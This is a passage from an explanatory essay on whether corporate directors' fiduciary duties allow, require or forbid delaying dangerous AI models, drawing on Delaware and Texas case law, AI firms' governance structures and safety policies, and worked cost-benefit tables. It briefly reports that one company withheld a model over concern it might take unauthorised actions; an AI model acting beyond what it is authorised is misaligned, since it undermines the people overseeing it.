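# Board fiduciary duties and restraint in developing dangerous technology

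## What boards are, whom they serve and what restraint could mean

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for running a company or nonprofit organisation. Directors are fiduciaries, which means they hold power on someone else's behalf and the law requires them to use it carefully and for its proper purpose. Lawyers divide this obligation into a duty of care, to decide with adequate information and after real deliberation, and a duty of loyalty, to act in good faith for the organisation and its proper beneficiaries or purpose.

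Courts worked out these duties mostly in disputes about money, such as those over mergers and executive pay. Some companies now build products that their own leaders think could kill people on a vast scale. The clearest examples are the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Restraint here means a decision to delay, set conditions on, withhold or stop the development or release of such a product. Whether directors' duties allow, require or forbid restraint depends a good deal on the kind of organisation the directors govern.

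### What a board decides and what it leaves to others

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board either manages the company's business or directs the people who do. In any large company, it does the latter. Boards appoint and supervise the officers and make the biggest decisions, such as selling the company or entering a major joint venture, according to Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for practising lawyers. The officers run the company from day to day and propose the strategies that the board approves. So most of what directors know about a new model comes from the people they are supposed to supervise. The statute allows for this by protecting directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts.

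Stockholders elect the directors, vote on a few fundamental transactions and can sell their shares, but they cannot order the company to release a product or hold one back. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, the trial court for most of the state's company disputes, refused to let stockholders rewrite the bylaws so that they could hire and fire officers themselves. Stockholders' main power comes from section 141(k), under which the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove directors without giving a reason. An investor who wants to force or prevent a delay therefore has to change the board.

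This division of labour is why the law calls directors fiduciaries. Stockholders put in capital that they cannot ordinarily demand back, and other people decide how to use it. Fiduciary duties protect the stockholders. In its 2013 ruling on the sale of the software company Trados, the Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors of an ordinary company must try to maximise its value over the long term for the benefit of its stockholders. Citing an earlier decision, the court said directors need not do what stockholders want at the moment, and it treated the choice of a time frame for the company's goals as the board's job.

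Because a board can plan for the long term, it can give up revenue this year for the sake of restraint. But it must still act for the benefit of stockholders, and a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

Nearly all of this is Delaware law. A US company's internal affairs follow the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its offices are. Anthropic, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco but is a Delaware corporation. A majority of Fortune 500 companies are also incorporated in Delaware, so its courts regularly hear corporate disputes and have built up a large body of case law on directors' duties. Courts elsewhere widely follow that case law, according to Practical Law, and most other states model their company statutes on either Delaware's or a model act.

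### May, must and must not

Three questions about restraint are easy to confuse: whether a board may restrain development, whether it must, and whether it must not. Showing that directors are free to delay does not show that they have to, because the same freedom protects an impatient board, provided that its members inform themselves and act honestly. Someone who argues that a board must not hold back, because that would sacrifice profit, has to show not only that directors serve stockholders but that no honest view of the stockholders' long-term interest could favour the delay.

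Each of these questions also has two answers, because the law measures directors in two ways. The standard of conduct is what directors ought to do. The American Law Institute's draft restatement of corporate governance law, *Tentative Draft No 1* (2022), treats this standard as the level of performance that directors and officers take on by joining the company, and separately covers when they are liable for falling short.

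The standard of review is the test a court uses to judge whether directors met the standard of conduct, and it determines what a plaintiff must plead and prove. It varies with the directors' conflicts of interest. If most of the board is disinterested and independent, the court usually applies the business judgment rule and leaves an informed, good-faith decision alone. Otherwise, the directors may have to show that what they did was entirely fair.

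The Delaware Court of Chancery has said that the standard of review is always more forgiving than the standard of conduct. A board can therefore fall short of what the law expects of it and still win in court. Whether directors ought to delay and whether they could be held liable for not delaying may have different answers, and legal advice about liability addresses only the second question.

### Who can bring the question to court

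Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim. Directors owe their fiduciary duties to the organisation and its beneficiaries, so outsiders usually lack standing to enforce those duties, even when the board's decisions could seriously harm them. People injured by a dangerous product may be able to sue the company for their injuries, but that is a different claim and usually comes too late to restrain the product's development.

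In an ordinary company, stockholders usually enforce directors' duties through a derivative suit, a lawsuit that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, most often against its own directors. Any damages go to the company. Because the decision to sue normally belongs to the board, the stockholder has to show either that the board wrongly refused a demand to sue or that a demand would have been futile because too many directors could not judge it impartially.

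The leading modern case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). Facebook's board had approved a change to the company's shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg transfer most of his stake and keep voting control. The company abandoned the plan, and a pension fund sued the directors to recover the millions it had cost the company. The fund lost because it had not shown that at least half the board was incapable of weighing the claim independently, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Supreme Court Announces New Demand Futility Test* (2021) explains. The court did not rule on whether the directors had done wrong. It also held that a stockholder cannot bypass the board by alleging carelessness if the company's charter already frees directors from paying damages for it. A stockholder would meet the same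 barrier whether suing over a board's decision to rush out a dangerous model or its decision to withhold a profitable one.

Whom a board serves also depends on the form of organisation. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against other interests. A nonprofit has no owners. If it has members, they take the place of stockholders in Delaware's rules on boards. The state's attorney general can go to court to protect a charity's purpose.

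| Form | Whom or what directors serve | Who appoints them | Who can sue them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | The company, for its stockholders' long-term benefit | Stockholders | The company, or stockholders on its behalf |
| PBC | A balance of stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company affects, and a stated public benefit | Stockholders | The company, or stockholders on its behalf; enforcing the balance takes a minimum shareholding |
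| Nonprofit | Its stated purpose | Members, or often the sitting board | The nonprofit itself, the attorney general and, in some cases, members or fellow directors |
| Company that a nonprofit or trust controls | Whatever the company's own form requires | The nonprofit or trust, for all or most seats | As for the company's own form; the attorney general can also act against a charitable parent |

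OpenAI and Anthropic both belong in the bottom row. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company, and an independent trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Both companies are PBCs, so their directors owe the duties of a PBC's directors no matter who appointed them. Choosing directors is also different from running the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive and would have to work through the directors it elects.

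The right-hand column does not include the general public. An attorney general comes closest, but only where there is a charity to protect. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

### Four kinds of restraint

A company can hold back at several points, and it makes a difference which one it picks.

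The earliest stage is the training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a model, so a delay here comes before the dangerous technology exists. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment (how far its behaviour matches what people intend). The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

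A board or an executive can also make the next step conditional on tests or safeguards. AI companies do this through safety frameworks, which are published rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before the next level of capability. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that a company which paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. They add that later versions of the commitment had already made an exception for roughly that situation. In April 2026, a revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) spelled out that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, so the qualified "must" it had imposed on itself had become,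 in the terms used above, a "may".

Some critics think ad hoc decisions to slow down are not enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry also needs predictable, verifiable pacing.

Withholding a finished product comes later, after the company has paid to develop it. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company was not satisfied that it would avoid unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). A withheld model remains on the company's servers, where staff may use it and thieves may try to steal it. OpenAI had also combined a delay with a condition the week before, when it paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident of having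 further safeguards.

The last kind of restraint is ending a programme. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

Of the four, only ending a programme would go to the board almost automatically. It changes the company's long-term strategy, and the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists setting and overseeing that strategy among the board's decisions. Executives tend to decide on the others unless the company's own rules send them to the board. Stokel-Walker reports that at OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas,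 told him that he had seen no explicit requirement for such decisions at Anthropic to go to the board.

Anthropic's February framework requires the board and the trust to approve the company's risk report if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the argument that the model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could go further with little burden by requiring the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability. Neither NPR nor WPXI mentions a board vote on the two decisions of autumn 2026.

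The law does not fix any of this. Officers work under the board's direction, so directors can require them to bring any of these decisions to the board, and can replace a chief executive who refuses.

### A six-month delay

An imagined case makes the duties easier to compare. The safety staff of an AI company tell its board that the next model has a small chance of causing mass harm, and that six months' delay would reduce it. Their best estimate is that the chance is one in a thousand, that the delay would cut it to one in ten thousand, and that the harm would kill 100,000 people. A competent colleague could dispute these figures. If they are right, the delay saves 90 lives on average, although by far the most likely outcome either way is that nobody dies. No statute forbids the release, and no director stands to gain personally from either choice.

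The people whom the delay might save are mostly not stockholders, while the company would bear the cost. The size of that cost is uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. One day's price is weak evidence, but it does count against the assumption that investors always punish caution. Amodei called even that delay substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The imagined board would therefore probably give up its company's lead by delaying six months, and if a less careful rival took the lead, some of the intended safety benefit might be lost too.

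## The duty of care and why courts let a board slow down

If a stockholder challenged the six-month delay, a court would first examine how the directors reached their decision, and it would usually end its review there. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of all material information reasonably available before they decide, and to look at it critically. Whether a board complied therefore depends on how carefully it studied the decision, not on whether it chose well.

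In Delaware, directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, not ordinary carelessness. The law firm Morris James, in *Court of Chancery Defines Unreasonable*, describes gross negligence as conduct so unreasonable that nobody could have made the same decision, and notes that real examples are hard to find. That description concerns the decision itself, but in the leading case the court looked mainly at how the directors had prepared.

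### An uninformed decision

*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) concerned the sale of Trans Union, which leased out railway cars. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was close to retirement. Without consulting his board, he settled on a price of $55 a share by working out what a buyer could finance with borrowed money. He then proposed the sale to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Pritzker agreed but wanted an answer within three days.

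The directors met on Saturday 20 September 1980, at a day's notice, and most did not know why. Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes. The merger agreement arrived too late for the directors to study, and Van Gorkom had not read it. The finance chief said $55 a share was at the low end of the fair range, but he had not valued the company. After about two hours the board approved the sale, and Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season.

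The Delaware Supreme Court held, over two dissents, that the directors had been grossly negligent. They had not found out how Van Gorkom arrived at the price, they did not know what the company was worth, and no emergency justified deciding so quickly. The directors pointed out that $55 was about 45% above the market price, that they were experienced (four of the outsiders ran companies of their own), and that a lawyer had warned them they might be sued for refusing. The court rejected these defenses. It also denied them the protection of the statute for directors who rely on officers' reports, which it read as covering good-faith reliance but not blind reliance.

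An AI company's board would resemble Trans Union's if a rival's imminent launch led it to approve a model after a short talk by the chief executive, without asking for the safety staff's findings. So would a board that cancelled a programme after reading one alarming article. The court's remark about emergencies suggests that directors who have to halt something overnight would get more latitude, though the case did not test this.

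Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a law-school casebook chapter, describes *Van Gorkom* as the one case in which Delaware courts held disinterested directors liable for damages for breaching the duty of care. Its editor doubts that they would do so on the same facts today. The case is therefore more useful for understanding how directors ought to act than for predicting whether they will be held liable.

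### How the business judgment rule works

Courts start by presuming that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was in the company's best interests. The plaintiff has to disprove at least one of these. Courts take this approach because a judge who reopened every decision would be managing the company in the board's place.

A plaintiff can rebut the presumption by showing that most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision or were beholden to someone who did. A plaintiff can also rebut it by showing gross negligence in gathering information or bad faith, such as knowingly breaking the law. The directors then face the stricter test of entire fairness, though they can still win. Courts developed that test largely for deals, where they can examine the bargaining and the price. It is less clear how they would apply it to a delay,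 which has no counterparty.

If the business judgment presumption holds, the court looks at whether the directors informed themselves and acted rationally, not whether they were right, as the Delaware law firm Ross Aronstam & Moritz explains in *Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule*.

The plaintiff's remaining argument is waste, which means an exchange so one-sided that no businessperson of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company got adequate value. Giving a finished model to a competitor for nothing, and for no reason, would probably qualify. Holding it back for six months of testing would not, because the company gets a safer product and a smaller chance of ruinous lawsuits. Courts have tolerated trades with much weaker justifications. Open Casebook gives the example of a New York court that absolved American Express's directors even though they had passed up a tax benefit worth $80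 million in today's money without any convincing advantage in return.

### Exculpation

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors, and the price of their liability insurance rose sharply. Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of the General Corporation Law, which allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. These exculpation clauses are now standard, but they cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or improper personal gain.

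Since 2022 a charter can also protect senior officers, but not against claims that belong to the company, including derivative suits. An executive who carelessly rushes a model to release therefore has less protection than the directors who carelessly approve the release.

Exculpation removes only liability for damages. The duty of care remains, and a court can still order a board to stop or undo an action. A company cannot protect its board much further through its charter. Practical Law describes a 2022 case, *Totta v. CCSB Financial*, in which a charter provided that the board's good-faith decisions on certain matters were conclusive. The Court of Chancery held that this did not change how it would review them. An AI company probably could not use a similar provision to put its safety delays beyond challenge.

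### Cases about going slower

The business judgment rule covers a board's refusal to act as long as the board actually made a decision. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a minority stockholder in the Chicago Cubs sued to make the directors install lights at the team's ballpark. By 1966, the other 19 major-league teams were all playing night games, and the Cubs had lost money on baseball for five years running. The stockholder alleged that Philip Wrigley, the president and owner of about 80% of the stock, thought baseball was a daytime sport, worried that night games would harm the neighbourhood, and had admitted that he was not interested in whether the Cubs would gain financially.

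The Illinois appeals court threw the case out, saying it would not interfere unless the directors' conduct at least bordered on fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges also offered business reasons of their own: a run-down neighbourhood might put off spectators, and the company had a long-term interest in the value of its property. They expressly did not decide whether Wrigley was right, but they held that directors' failure to "follow the crowd" of competitors is not a dereliction of duty, even when their own company is losing money (opinion in the Caselaw Access Project archive).

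Among the older cases, this is about the closest to an AI company declining to match a rival's release. The Cubs played no home night games until 1988. But the decision has limits as a precedent. It comes from an intermediate Illinois court, although the Cubs were a Delaware corporation, and the plaintiff pleaded his case badly, never alleging that night games would bring a net benefit after the extra costs.

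*Paramount v. Time* carries more weight, because it comes from Delaware's Supreme Court and far more money was at stake. In 1989 the magazine publisher Time was about to merge with Warner when Paramount offered Time's stockholders $175 a share in cash, later raised to $200. Time's directors refused because they thought Warner offered more in the long run and they wanted to protect Time's editorial integrity. To avoid a stockholder vote they might have lost, they turned the merger into a purchase of Warner and took on between $7 billion and $10 billion of debt to pay for it.

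The court declined to stop them. According to the opinion on Justia, a board's duty to manage the company includes "the selection of a time frame for achievement of corporate goals", and directors may not hand that duty to stockholders. They do not have to abandon a deliberately conceived plan for a short-term profit unless the plan clearly has no basis. The court also accepted that directors can conclude, without any breach of faith, that the shares' market price does not reflect their true value. A drop in the share price after a delay would therefore not show that the board had done wrong.

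Trans Union's board lost in *Van Gorkom* after accepting a large premium in two hours, while Time's board won in court after rejecting one. The two boards differed mostly in how well they had prepared. Time's board had been studying how to expand since 1983, 12 of its 16 directors were independent outsiders, and those outsiders often met without management.

Time's directors, however, were waiting for a larger return, and the court described the board's authority as one to set a course "designed to enhance corporate profitability". Whether they could have waited solely for strangers' benefit depends on whose interests count, which is a question about the duty of loyalty. Directors also have less freedom to choose a time frame when control of the company is at stake. If they put the company up for sale, or respond to a bid by abandoning their strategy and breaking the company up, they must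 seek the best price available. If they fend off a bid, they must first show that they had reasonable grounds for seeing a threat and that their response was proportionate. An AI company's board would therefore face closer review for rejecting a bidder who planned to cut safety testing than for postponing a model.

### Three boards and one model

Suppose the imagined AI company's directors read the safety staff's report, question a colleague who disputes its figures, and ask how much a six-month delay would cost and whether a rival would overtake them. They vote to wait, and a stockholder sues over the lost revenue. The directors have informed themselves, have nothing personal to gain, and can cite the company's exposure to lawsuits and its customers' trust as reasons for waiting. The court would very probably dismiss the case without deciding whether the risk was one in a thousand.

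Suppose a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people and wipe out the company's entire value, and the delay cuts the chance of it from 0.1% to 0.01%. On average, the delay saves 90 lives and preserves 0.09% of the company's value. Losing the lead for half a year could easily cost the company more than that 0.09%, so on this narrow calculation the delay may be a bad deal for stockholders. A board could reply that the calculation leaves out regulation, reputation and the smaller accidents that better testing would also prevent. Under the business judgment rule, the board does not have to win this argument in court, provided the directors honestly believe waiting is good for the company.

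Now suppose the directors study the same documents and release the model on schedule, because they think the estimate is too unreliable to act on, or that a less careful company would release a similar model if they waited. The rule protects them too. It would normally still protect that decision if the catastrophe happened, because courts judge a decision on the information reasonably available when the board made it. Ignoring new warnings after the launch would instead fall under the duty of oversight.

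The third board approves the release in ten minutes after the chief executive tells the directors that testing went well. They ask no questions, though they could have gotten the safety report, which sits unread on the company's servers, by asking just one. This resembles *Van Gorkom*, and a court might well find gross negligence.

The directors would still probably pay nothing. The charter almost certainly exculpates them, and under the *Zuckerberg* ruling that would normally stop a derivative suit for carelessness too. The company may also have no losses to recover. If the safety staff are right, there is no catastrophe 999 times out of 1,000, and the company is richer for having released early. In the remaining case, the families of the dead would get nothing from a derivative suit.

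To overcome the exculpation clause, the stockholder would have to prove something worse than carelessness, for example that the directors deliberately avoided the report. A stockholder who found out in time could ask a court to block the release, but outsiders rarely see the safety report on an unreleased model. If the release never came before the board, there would be no decision for the business judgment rule to protect, and the claim would be for failure to monitor.

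### Texas and SpaceX

Texas law gives directors even stronger protection, and it now governs SpaceX, the owner of the frontier AI company xAI. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024. Two years later it acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the company went public.

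The relevant statute is the Texas Legislature's *Relating to the formation, governance, and internal management of domestic entities*, a 2025 act better known as S.B. 29. Its presumptions apply automatically to companies with voting shares on a national stock exchange, and other companies can opt in. The presumptions resemble Delaware's and expressly cover "declining to take any action" as well as taking it. A plaintiff must rebut one of them and also prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers, or a knowing violation of the law.

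Gross negligence is not on that list. In Delaware, an exculpation clause protects careless directors from damages, but they could still face an injunction. In a listed Texas company, neither the company nor its shareholders have any cause of action against directors for carelessness. This protection also covers officers, and it applies without an exculpation clause.

S.B. 29 also lets many companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3%, before they can bring a derivative suit. A man with 100 shares in Southwest Airlines sued its directors after the airline ended its free-baggage policy. In March 2026 a federal court dismissed his case because he fell short of the airline's new 3% threshold, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold For Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026). SpaceX also chose 3%, a stake worth about $53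 billion at the $135 a share it expected to charge in its public offering. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach the threshold, but few groups could assemble that much.

The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2025) presents the law as a way to shield directors from frivolous suits, but large investors see it differently. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), that the company's rules on lawsuits and voting would together leave public shareholders with little ability to hold the board to account. Some of those rules go beyond the 3% threshold, and no court has tested them. Jarvis (2026), in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, reports that lawyers expect challenges to SpaceX's ban on class actions and its rules steering disputes into a Texas court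 or arbitration.

A shareholder who sued SpaceX's directors over the quality of their decision would have little chance of winning, whether they had held back a Grok model for a year or released it over their own safety staff's objections. But SpaceX expected Elon Musk to hold about 82% of the votes after the offering, enough to decide who sits on the board. Directors who wanted a delay he opposed would therefore have more reason to worry about him than about a lawsuit.

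## The duty of loyalty in an ordinary company

A board can study a six-month delay as carefully as a court would require and still breach its duty of loyalty if it delays for the benefit of anyone other than the company and its stockholders.

Most loyalty cases are about self-interest. A director who votes to hold back a model because he owns shares in a rival is disloyal. The motive need not be financial. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted an earlier judge's list of emotions that can lead a director astray, which included envy, revenge, shame and pride. That list would cover a director who cancelled a programme mainly to be remembered for saving the world.

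The duty of loyalty is less clear for a director who has nothing to gain and only wants to protect people outside the company. This matters because directors who knowingly serve interests other than the ones they are bound to serve lose the protection of an exculpation clause and could personally owe damages.

### Shareholder primacy

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors must run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit and may help other people only as a means to that end. Its most famous statement comes from *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919.

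In the summer of 1916 the Ford Motor Company had nearly $54 million in cash and bonds and could expect to make more than $60 million in the coming year. Henry Ford, who controlled the board, planned to pay only the regular dividends of $1.2 million a year, double the factory and build an iron smelter. He also planned to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, giving up at least $48 million in revenue. The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders, sued. Ford argued in his written defence that low prices had always been good for the company in the long run, but his testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public.

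The court held that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and that directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not replace it with another. It upheld an order to pay a special dividend of about $19.3 million. But it lifted the lower court's ban on the smelter and the expansion, reasoning that companies often have to plan far ahead and that judges "are not business experts". It also did not block the price cut.

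Ford kept his expansion plan and lost only some cash that the plan did not need. Postponing a product is more like his price cut than his hoard of cash, because it is a costly business decision with an uncertain effect on long-term profits. Rhee (2023) describes the line about stockholders' profit as a gratuitous remark. That seems fair for the expansion, which the court allowed, but less so for the dividend, where the judges had to explain why Ford could not keep the money. The ruling also comes from Michigan, so it does not bind Delaware's courts.

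In *eBay v. Newmark*, a Delaware court took a similar view of what companies are for. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster ran the classified-advertising site craigslist and owned most of it, while eBay owned 28.4%. When eBay started to compete with craigslist, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to build up a large stake. The pill effectively prevented eBay from selling its shares as a single block. The men said they wanted to protect craigslist's public-service culture from a future owner who, after they died, might start charging for more listings.

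The judge did not believe the directors. He found that they had adopted the pill to punish eBay, and he cancelled it. He would have rejected the plan even if their explanation had been true, because directors of a for-profit company cannot use a pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects maximising stockholders' wealth. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that", he wrote. He admired their wish to serve the public, but they had chosen to form a corporation and had taken eBay's money.

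This case is the strongest Delaware authority against a board that restrains development purely for the public's sake, though its facts are quite different from a product delay. Nobody asked the court to make craigslist charge for its listings, and the judge noted that the two men could keep the site as it was while they held a majority. They had to justify the pill to the court because it was a takeover defence. By contrast, the judge said that when a court reviews an everyday decision under the business judgment rule, it would not question a rational belief that higher wages, gifts to charity or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders.

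Directors lose most of that latitude once they decide to sell the company. In *Revlon* (1986), the board of a cosmetics company was fighting a hostile bid from Pantry Pride. The cosmetics company had bought back some of its shares with notes, a form of debt, and the notes had since lost value. The directors then agreed to sell the company to an investment firm for $57.25 a share, partly because the firm promised to support the notes' price. They also gave the firm terms that would have stopped the bidding, although Pantry Pride had offered $56.25 and vowed to beat any offer the firm made. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. It said a board may look after other groups if doing so is rationally related to some benefit for stockholders, but not during an auction.

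Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Court of Chancery opinion about the social media company Meta, explains why the timing matters. A company that stays in business may gain from treating its lenders well, because it will want to borrow again. Stockholders who are about to be paid off in cash gain nothing from that. The same reasoning applies to safety. An ordinary AI company could spend heavily on testing for the sake of its reputation, but if its board had decided on a cash sale, it could not take a lower bid because the buyer promised to test more. (The position of PBC boards is different.)

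### The rival views

In 1931 the law professor Adolf Berle argued that managers hold all their powers for the benefit of shareholders. Merrick Dodd replied the following year that a company has a social role as well as a profit-making one. Their exchange is the usual starting point for the stakeholder view that directors also serve employees, customers, creditors and the community. Dodd accepted that the law of his day supported Berle, but predicted that it would change. Berle said in 1954 that Dodd had won, but Laster argues that Berle meant only that managers now thought as Dodd did.

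In 1999, Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout gave the stakeholder view a more modern form, describing the board as a referee among everyone who commits money or effort to a company, including its workers and lenders. This helps a board that wants to protect its staff, but it does less for people who have committed nothing to the company, such as a stranger overseas whom its product might kill. Even this fairly generous version of the stakeholder view may therefore leave out most of a catastrophe's victims.

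In 2005, Einer Elhauge of Harvard Law School argued that directors already have legal discretion to sacrifice some profit in the public interest. Courts accept almost any plausible business reason for a decision, so in practice they cannot stop directors from doing this, and in Elhauge's view the law is not really meant to prevent it.

Leo Strine, who later became Delaware's chief justice, spent years disputing such claims. In 2015 he wrote that directors must treat stockholders' welfare as their only end, and that people who pretend otherwise distract from the regulation that would protect workers and the environment. By 2021 he had become more sympathetic to reformers, though he still thought the law put stockholders first. He encouraged directors to respect everyone the company affects, provided the directors were also trying to advance stockholders' interests.

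Strine is right about Delaware's standard of conduct, and none of the Delaware cases described here supports Elhauge's view of what directors ought to do. But Elhauge's view is quite accurate about what courts will stop directors from doing. Many other states have statutes that let directors weigh the interests of employees or communities, but Delaware has no such statute for ordinary companies.

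### How far long-term value will stretch

A loyal board can consider the public's safety as long as it sees some benefit to stockholders. Laster rejects as a caricature the idea that directors have to ignore the harm their company does to society. He writes that a company that keeps causing serious harm will become a pariah and so won't produce lasting value.

The benefit can be fairly speculative. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), a company was about to sell a business for around $700 a share. Shortly before the sale closed, it used a contractual right to buy out its retired executives at $162.46 a share, which left $60 million more for the other shareholders. The retirees sued and lost. Laster comments that the directors could just as lawfully have let the retirees keep their shares, if they honestly believed that employees would work harder and stay longer if they saw the company treat its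 retirees well.

An AI company's board could similarly argue that some researchers will not work for a lab they consider reckless. But the directors have to believe the reasons they give. If they privately think the delay is bad for stockholders and have a lawyer write up business reasons afterwards, they are acting in bad faith. Bad faith is hard for a plaintiff to prove, but internal messages can expose it, and the judge in *eBay* rejected the directors' explanation after hearing them testify.

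Now suppose the directors candidly record in the minutes that the delay will leave stockholders billions of dollars worse off, that they expect no offsetting benefit to the company, and that they are delaying to protect the public. Those minutes would give a plaintiff the evidence of bad faith that is normally hard to find. The business judgment rule would probably not protect the directors, and neither would an exculpation clause. Laster reasoned that if Meta's directors had been pursuing the wrong objective, as the plaintiff alleged, they might have acted in bad faith, and the company's exculpation clause would not have covered them.

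It is less clear what remedy a court would then order. Courts ordered a dividend in *Dodge*, cancelled a takeover defence in *eBay*, and blocked deal-protection terms in *Revlon*. None of those boards had to pay damages for an operating decision. A judge might also be very reluctant to order the release of a product that the company's own directors think could kill people. Still, damages are possible in principle, and a director's lawyer would certainly warn of that risk.

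The duty of loyalty also forbids directors from knowingly breaking the law for profit. If a statute requires a delay, directors must comply even if the delay costs stockholders money.

### What a delay is worth, and to whom

The gap between stockholders' interests and everyone else's can be very large. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would do $20 trillion of damage and wipe out the company. Waiting six months would cost the company $10 billion and cut the chance to 0.5%.

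The owners gain 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, from waiting, but the delay costs $10 billion, so they lose $7.5 billion on balance. Society as a whole gains 0.5% of $20 trillion, or $100 billion, which is ten times the cost of the delay.

Some investors fall in between. A pension fund that owns shares in almost every large company would lose money on all its other holdings in the disaster. If investors like this bear a fifth of the damage, or $4 trillion, the delay saves them $20 billion.

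The delay breaks even when it cuts the probability of the loss by its cost divided by the size of the loss. For the owners, that is $10 billion divided by $500 billion, or 2 percentage points.

| Whose losses count | Loss in a disaster | Benefit of the delay | Smallest cut worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's owners, as owners | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | 2 percentage points |
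| Diversified investors | $4 trillion | $20 billion | 0.25 points |
| Society | $20 trillion | $100 billion | 0.05 points |

The chance of disaster without a delay is only 1%, so no delay could cut it by 2 percentage points. Even a delay that removed the danger completely would be worth only $5 billion to the owners, and it would cost them $10 billion.

These calculations treat a small chance of a huge loss as equal to its average cost, although many people would pay extra to avoid ruin. They also assume that the company is worth $500 billion if no disaster happens, and that a rival does not cause the same disaster in the meantime. The table counts the full $10 billion as a cost to each group, which overstates the cost to the last two. Some of the lost sales would go to competitors, which diversified investors also own.

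The owners' figure is so low partly because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but are not personally responsible for the company's debts. If the victims of a $20 trillion disaster won every lawsuit against a $500 billion company, they would recover about 2.5% of their losses before the company ran out of money. A board that looked only at the company's finances would have no reason to count the other 97.5%.

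The problem largely goes away for smaller accidents. If a faulty model did $50 billion of damage and the courts made the company pay, the owners would bear the full cost and would want the board to be as careful as society wants it to be. This incentive fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, so it is weakest for the worst disasters.

The delay would still be lawful if the directors honestly believed that its other business benefits were worth at least $7.5 billion, or 1.5% of the company's value. But a board thinking only of its stockholders could just as honestly decide against the delay.

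### The diversified investors' lawsuit

If directors had to serve investors like the pension fund, they would have to delay in this example, since $20 billion is more than $10 billion. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, asked a Delaware court to recognise a duty to serve such investors. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to look beyond the returns of single companies, supported his suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024), a post on a website for corporate lawyers.

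McRitchie sued the directors and officers of Meta. He alleged, based on press reports of leaked documents, that the company pursued its users' attention in ways that harmed teenagers' mental health, political debate and public health. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them were broadly diversified. He argued that these investors' returns depend mainly on how the whole economy does. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, controlled Meta and had a stake of about $67.6 billion in the company itself. McRitchie argued that this concentrated holding was a conflict of interest, and that the directors would therefore have to prove that their decisions had been entirely fair.

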